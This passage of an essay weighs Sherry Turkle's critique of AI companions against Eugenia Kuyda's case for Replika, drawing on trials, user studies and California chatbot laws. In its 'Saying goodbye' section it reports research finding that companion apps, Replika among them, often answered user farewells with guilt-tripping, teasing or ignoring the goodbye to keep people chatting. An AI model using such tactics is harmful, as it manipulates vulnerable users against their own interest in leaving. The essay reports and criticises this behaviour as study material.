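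The trial has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in, and might have expected a break from AI to do them good. More people dropped out of the one-day group, 26% against 14%, although the result held when the researchers adjusted for this. And 42% of the comments from people in the two-week group described little or no change in their social lives. Still, I give this trial more weight than the surveys of heavy users, because the researchers chose at random who stopped.

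### Do users get worse at empathy?

Time spent with people is fairly easy to measure. There is far less evidence on Turkle's more distinctive fear, that people come to expect their friends to behave like chatbots. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) proposes a suitable test, in which people would use more or less empathic chatbots over many sessions and then rate the sympathy of human beings. The paper is theoretical and reports no results. The title of a 2026 paper by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*, is very nearly Turkle's prediction. But the paper concerns chatbots that flatter, so it would not be evidence against a companion that argued back, as Micah did.

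Users' accounts are mixed. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which is about young adults with AI partners, one woman called the relationship "a trial run" and said it had made her more confident with people as she started college. A minority felt less at ease with people afterwards. One, used to constant validation from a chatbot, reported having "lost some of my ability to provide that same comfort to someone else." This is one person's impression, but it describes the loss Turkle has in mind.

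In *If I Can See You* (2026), a participant imagining an AI partner with a virtual body thought that real relationships might seem "rather flawed" by comparison, but also that such a partner could help awkward people practise conversation. The users in *Digital Companionship* (2025) treated chatbots as complements to other people and said that only humans could meet some of their needs. They still noticed something missing, so pretend empathy had not become empathy enough for them.

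Turkle has also pointed to a longer decline in empathy. The psychologist Sara Konrath and her colleagues combined decades of questionnaires from American college students and found that empathy had fallen between 1979 and 2009, most steeply after 2000. Turkle took this as a sign that screens were harming conversation. But in a later update with data up to 2018, Konrath found that young Americans' scores had been rising again since about 2008. Smartphones and social media became widespread in those years, so the recovery is hard to reconcile with the view that they caused the decline.

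Neither set of figures provides much evidence about chatbots. The decline ended years before Replika existed, and the update covers only years before ChatGPT came out. The questionnaires also rely on people rating their own empathy. If Turkle is right that people are lowering their standard for what counts as empathy, they could keep rating themselves highly while becoming less empathic.

### Which came first

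When critics blame companion apps for loneliness, Kuyda replies that "we were already there before." Turkle answers that the technology industry helped cause that earlier loneliness. She argues that social media got people used to turning to a screen when they were sad or bored, and that the industry now offers chatbots to the people its earlier products left lonely. "Technology exacerbates the problem and then says only technology can solve it," she told Laine Perfas.

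Experiments give some support to the first half of this. Zhao and colleagues cite trials in which people who gave up social media socialized more offline and felt better. But Turkle's complaint fits a social media company that adds chatbot friends to its own platform much better than it fits a small startup like Luka, because Kuyda did not cause the loneliness she says she wants to relieve.

People who were lonely before they downloaded a companion app can still become lonelier because of it. The three-week trial of Replika found no significant change in loneliness in either direction. To support a claim that companions can lead people out of loneliness, Kuyda would need a trial showing that they reduce it.

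## The defence that companions can be built to support human ties

Kuyda has warned about companion chatbots in stronger terms than many of their critics. In TED's *Can AI Companions Help Combat Loneliness?*, a talk posted in January 2025, she called them "potentially the most dangerous tech that humans ever created." According to Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship*, which quotes much of the talk, the danger she imagines is companions so well suited to their users that people stay healthy and productive but lose the will to deal with one another.

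Turkle has the same fear, and Kuyda seems to have learned some of it from her. In the interview published by Masters of Scale, Kuyda said developers should think about what AI will do to people as well as for them. She credited Turkle with the idea and called her "a brilliant mind." The two disagree about where the risk of substitution comes from. Turkle objects to any machine that performs care, while Kuyda blames companies that build companions to maximise the time and attention users give them. If Kuyda is right, a company with better aims could build a safe companion.

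### A companion that sends people away

Kuyda thinks companions could either replace friends or complement them, much as nuclear power can be dangerous or useful. She compares a companion built for engagement to a codependent partner. A good one would notice that its user hadn't spoken to a friend for a couple of months and suggest sending a note. It might also suggest a walk to a user who had been scrolling for five hours, or help partners settle an argument.

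In her TED talk, Kuyda described a widower, married for 40 years, whose Replika gave him the confidence to meet people and start dating, and a woman who found the strength to leave an abusive relationship. Kuyda picked these stories, so they don't show how often this happens. They do show how talking to a machine could lead to more contact with people, whereas Turkle expects it to let them avoid practising that contact.

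Kuyda wants a companion to offer its user the unconditional acceptance that the American psychologist Carl Rogers wanted therapists to offer their clients. She says her friend Roman Mazurenko accepted her in this way, and she wanted Replika to do the same for others. But Rogers also thought therapists had to be genuine and actually feel the acceptance they expressed, which supports Turkle's critique more than Kuyda's defence. Weizenbaum's ELIZA imitated a Rogerian therapist without any such feeling.

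Acceptance can also make a companion too easy to live with. In NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots*, Turkle says people need the stress of friction with others to stay in real relationships. Kuyda partly agrees, since she wants a companion to challenge its user at times. A good therapist can accept a client and still disagree with them, but a company may find it hard to sell a companion that disagrees to people who want acceptance.

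Other technology executives have described AI that brings people together without being anyone's friend. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has imagined AI organising a get-together for an elderly neighbour. The dating app Hinge uses AI to coach people on their profiles, which Barcay, of the Center for Humane Technology, describes as a way to get them off the app and onto good dates. These uses fit the complement claim better than Replika does because they end with people meeting.

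### How to measure flourishing

Kuyda would use a flourishing metric to judge a companion by whether its users' lives improve. The metric draws on research at Harvard and covers purpose, close relationships, mental and physical health, and financial stability. She prefers this to measuring happiness because someone in mourning can be unhappy and still be living well.

Weighing one part against another is harder. Suppose a user sleeps better and feels calmer, but sees her sister half as often. Kuyda wouldn't simply count social contact, because she thinks some friends are worth dropping and time alone can be good for people. Her approach is sensible, but it would also let a company count a user's shrinking circle of friends as progress.

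Asking users how they are doing would not be enough to show that a companion supports human ties. In the three-week trial of Replika, some people credited it with social benefits that a separate measure did not confirm. A Replika connected to email and a calendar could count calls and dinners instead, but users would lose some privacy. With either method, the company would need a comparison group. It could randomly assign some users a companion that encourages them to contact friends and other users a companion that doesn't, then follow both groups for a year.

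Outsiders would also need to see the results, including the bad ones, because the company would profit from a good score. Kuyda told Rödder that Replika was measuring its effects and working with researchers, but did not mention an independent auditor.

Some critics of companions also want AI judged by whether it helps people flourish. The MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn, who has written with Turkle against artificial intimacy, argues in a podcast from the Ryan Institute on Complexity that AI should be evaluated by how well it improves lives instead of by short-term engagement. Replika's defenders therefore can't rely on a flourishing metric until someone has applied it and Replika has done well.

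### Replika's own record

In early 2023 Replika removed erotic role-play, in which users and their chatbots acted out sexual scenes. Some users had complained that their Replikas were sexting them unprompted. Others felt that their companion's personality had changed after the update. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) describes reactions resembling grief.

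Kuyda spoke to hundreds of users by phone and later admitted that some safety updates had been too strong. That March the company restored erotic role-play, but only for people who had joined before February. It also introduced a version history so users could go back to an older model. Kuyda said that if she woke up to a husband five times smarter, she would want her regular husband back.

The company had good reason to stop unwanted sexual messages. But Kuyda's comparison with a husband makes the company's power over its users look more worrying, because it can change a companion overnight with a software update and no one has that power over a husband. It is also unclear whether removing the feature or restoring it would have scored better on a flourishing metric. Removing it caused distress, and restoring it relieved some of that distress by returning people to the attachment that had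 made them so vulnerable.

Kuyda's answer to the problem of incentives is to charge users, so that the company doesn't have to sell their attention to advertisers. Eventually she would like people to pay what they think the help was worth. For now Replika sells subscriptions, which start at $79.99 a year according to the price listing *Replika AI Companion*. A flat fee gives the company less reason to prolong each conversation than advertising would. But the company still needs people to renew, and a user who has made friends and no longer needs Replika may cancel.

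When Rödder suggested that charging for intimate features could tie users more closely to the app, Kuyda replied, "If it helps you feel better – why not?" Her reply seems to conflict with her flourishing metric, which she proposed because feeling better is not the same as living well.

### Saying goodbye

A companion meant to support human ties should at least let its users leave. De Freitas and his co-authors tested whether six apps did. In 200 conversations per app, they had the language model GPT-4o play a user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative. They counted replies that made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, pressed for an answer, ignored the goodbye or pretended to hold the user back.

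Of Replika's 200 replies, 62 (31%) were manipulative. Across Replika and four other popular apps, the rate averaged 37.4% and ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

No person was trying to leave these conversations, although the paper's abstract refers to "real farewells." The researchers also created a new Replika profile each time, so the figure may not apply to someone who has used the app for years. Some of the replies they counted are mild, and a human friend might well say "You're leaving already?" Replika can also respond considerately. When Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Kuyda for Masters of Scale, told her Replika that she had to get ready for dinner, it told her to go so that she wouldn't be late.

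A second study tested whether such replies keep people talking. In it, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion they had built. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing. Curiosity explained much of this difference, while some of the other replies made people angry enough to write back. Enjoyment did not explain the extra time, which seems to support Kuyda's view that time spent is a poor measure of what a companion does for its users.

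Replika's developers may not have intended it to discourage users from leaving, since a model could learn to do this from the human conversation and fiction it was trained on. But a company that judged its product by whether its users flourish should look for such replies and remove them. Flourish's result supports Kuyda's general claim that a companion can be built to let people leave, but it also makes Replika's result harder to excuse.

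### Thao Ha's defence

TechCrunch's *AI companions* describes a New York event, held by the debate organisation Open to Debate, at which Thao Ha, a psychologist at Arizona State University, defended AI companions. Ha called AI companionship an evolution of love. She said a companion listens without ego or judgement and is curious about its user's thoughts, and asked the audience to compare it with a partner who claims to be listening while scrolling on a phone. Her defence does not rely on the claim that companions improve human relationships.

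Ha concedes that AI has no consciousness, so she does not claim that it "can authentically love us," but she thinks people can still have the experience of being loved. She therefore grants much of Turkle's first claim but denies that it settles the matter. Someone with no attentive partner and little prospect of finding one may reasonably value the experience for its own sake. But Ha compares a companion at its best with a partner at their worst. Her comparison gives people with ordinary, sometimes inattentive partners little reason to prefer a machine, and persuading them to prefer one would bring about the substitution that Kuyda fears.

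Her opponent was Justin Garcia, who directs the Kinsey Institute and advises the dating company Match.com. He replied that constant validation is not good for people. He rejected companions as a permanent model for relationships but accepted them as training wheels, for example to help neurodivergent people who are anxious about dating practise flirting or resolving conflict. This version of the complement claim is narrower and easier to test, since researchers could check whether people who practised with a chatbot went on more dates.

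Garcia also said that people can't thrive with something they don't trust, and cited a poll in which 65% of Americans had little trust in AI to make ethical decisions. Ha answered that users trust their companions with their most intimate stories. Her answer is better evidence about users, because people can distrust AI in general and still confide in their own chatbot. But the farewell study suggests this trust may sometimes be misplaced.

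### Turkle's rules

Connect Speakers Bureau's *The Human Cost Of Talking To Machines* reports that Turkle proposed three rules for designers at a symposium on AI and human flourishing on 10 April 2025 (MIT Media Lab, *AHA Symposium 2025*, 2025). Her first rule was that children should not be consumers of relational AI, which MIT's *Chatbots in Children's Toys* defines as programs that pretend to have a self. She fears that an agreeable machine would let children skip the unpredictable relationships with people from which they learn empathy.

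Kuyda agrees that companies should keep companions away from children for now, though she expects there will eventually be good ones for children. Replika is for adults only, but Rödder found that new users only had to state their age. Kuyda rejected identity checks because the company would have to store sensitive documents. That concern is fair, but odd given that the company is testing a Replika that reads its users' email.

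Turkle's second rule was to ask whether a product builds "greater internal structure and resiliency" or only teaches people to act as if they were doing better. This resembles the flourishing metric but is more demanding, because a user might report more confidence, and even make more phone calls, without becoming better able to cope alone. Turkle also warned that the first three weeks may not be the best guide to how a chatbot changes someone. She is right about that, but unless she says what evidence of inner strength she would accept, no companion could pass her test.

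The third rule was not to make products that pretend to be a person. Turkle's objection to chatbots saying "I" goes further, since a program can say "I" while disclosing that it is software. A Replika that followed the third rule might still remind a user to call a friend, but it could no longer tell the user that it missed them. If Turkle means the rule strictly, it excludes companions like Replika whether or not they build inner strength.

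### Industry standards and the law

Kuyda told Rödder that she doesn't like legal regulation and expects the industry to develop better standards with researchers. She told Masters of Scale that the technology changes too fast for governments to regulate. She wants companies to tell users what their companion is designed to achieve and how it makes money, and says most founders have good intentions. But she also says that the wrong incentives could make companions disastrous, and good intentions do not remove those incentives. Her comparison with nuclear power also weakens her case, because few people would leave nuclear safety to the industry.

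The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a law in force since 1 January 2026, requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user could mistake it for a human. The company must also have a published protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or encouraging the minor to engage in sexual conduct. Companies must report annually on crisis referrals from July 2027, and people harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 for each one.

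A second law, signed on 10 September 2026, goes further for minors. It limits how long they can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). OpenAI supported it, so at least one large developer does not share Kuyda's preference for leaving the matter to the industry.

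These laws do much less than Turkle wants. Minors can still use relational AI, and a chatbot can still tell an adult that it loves them as long as nobody would mistake it for a human. In *A 14-Year-Old Boy Killed Himself to Get Closer to a Chatbot*, Turkle and Pataranutaporn had already argued that guardrails and age limits were worth discussing but distracted from the fact that artificial intimacy can't replace human connection.

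The first law also requires little of Replika that Kuyda hadn't already accepted. She says Replika tells users it is an AI and refers people at risk of suicide to hotlines. A stricter draft would have addressed her main worry. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the draft required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more engagement. Legislators left that requirement out of the final law, which has no rule against a companion pleading with an adult who is trying to say goodbye.
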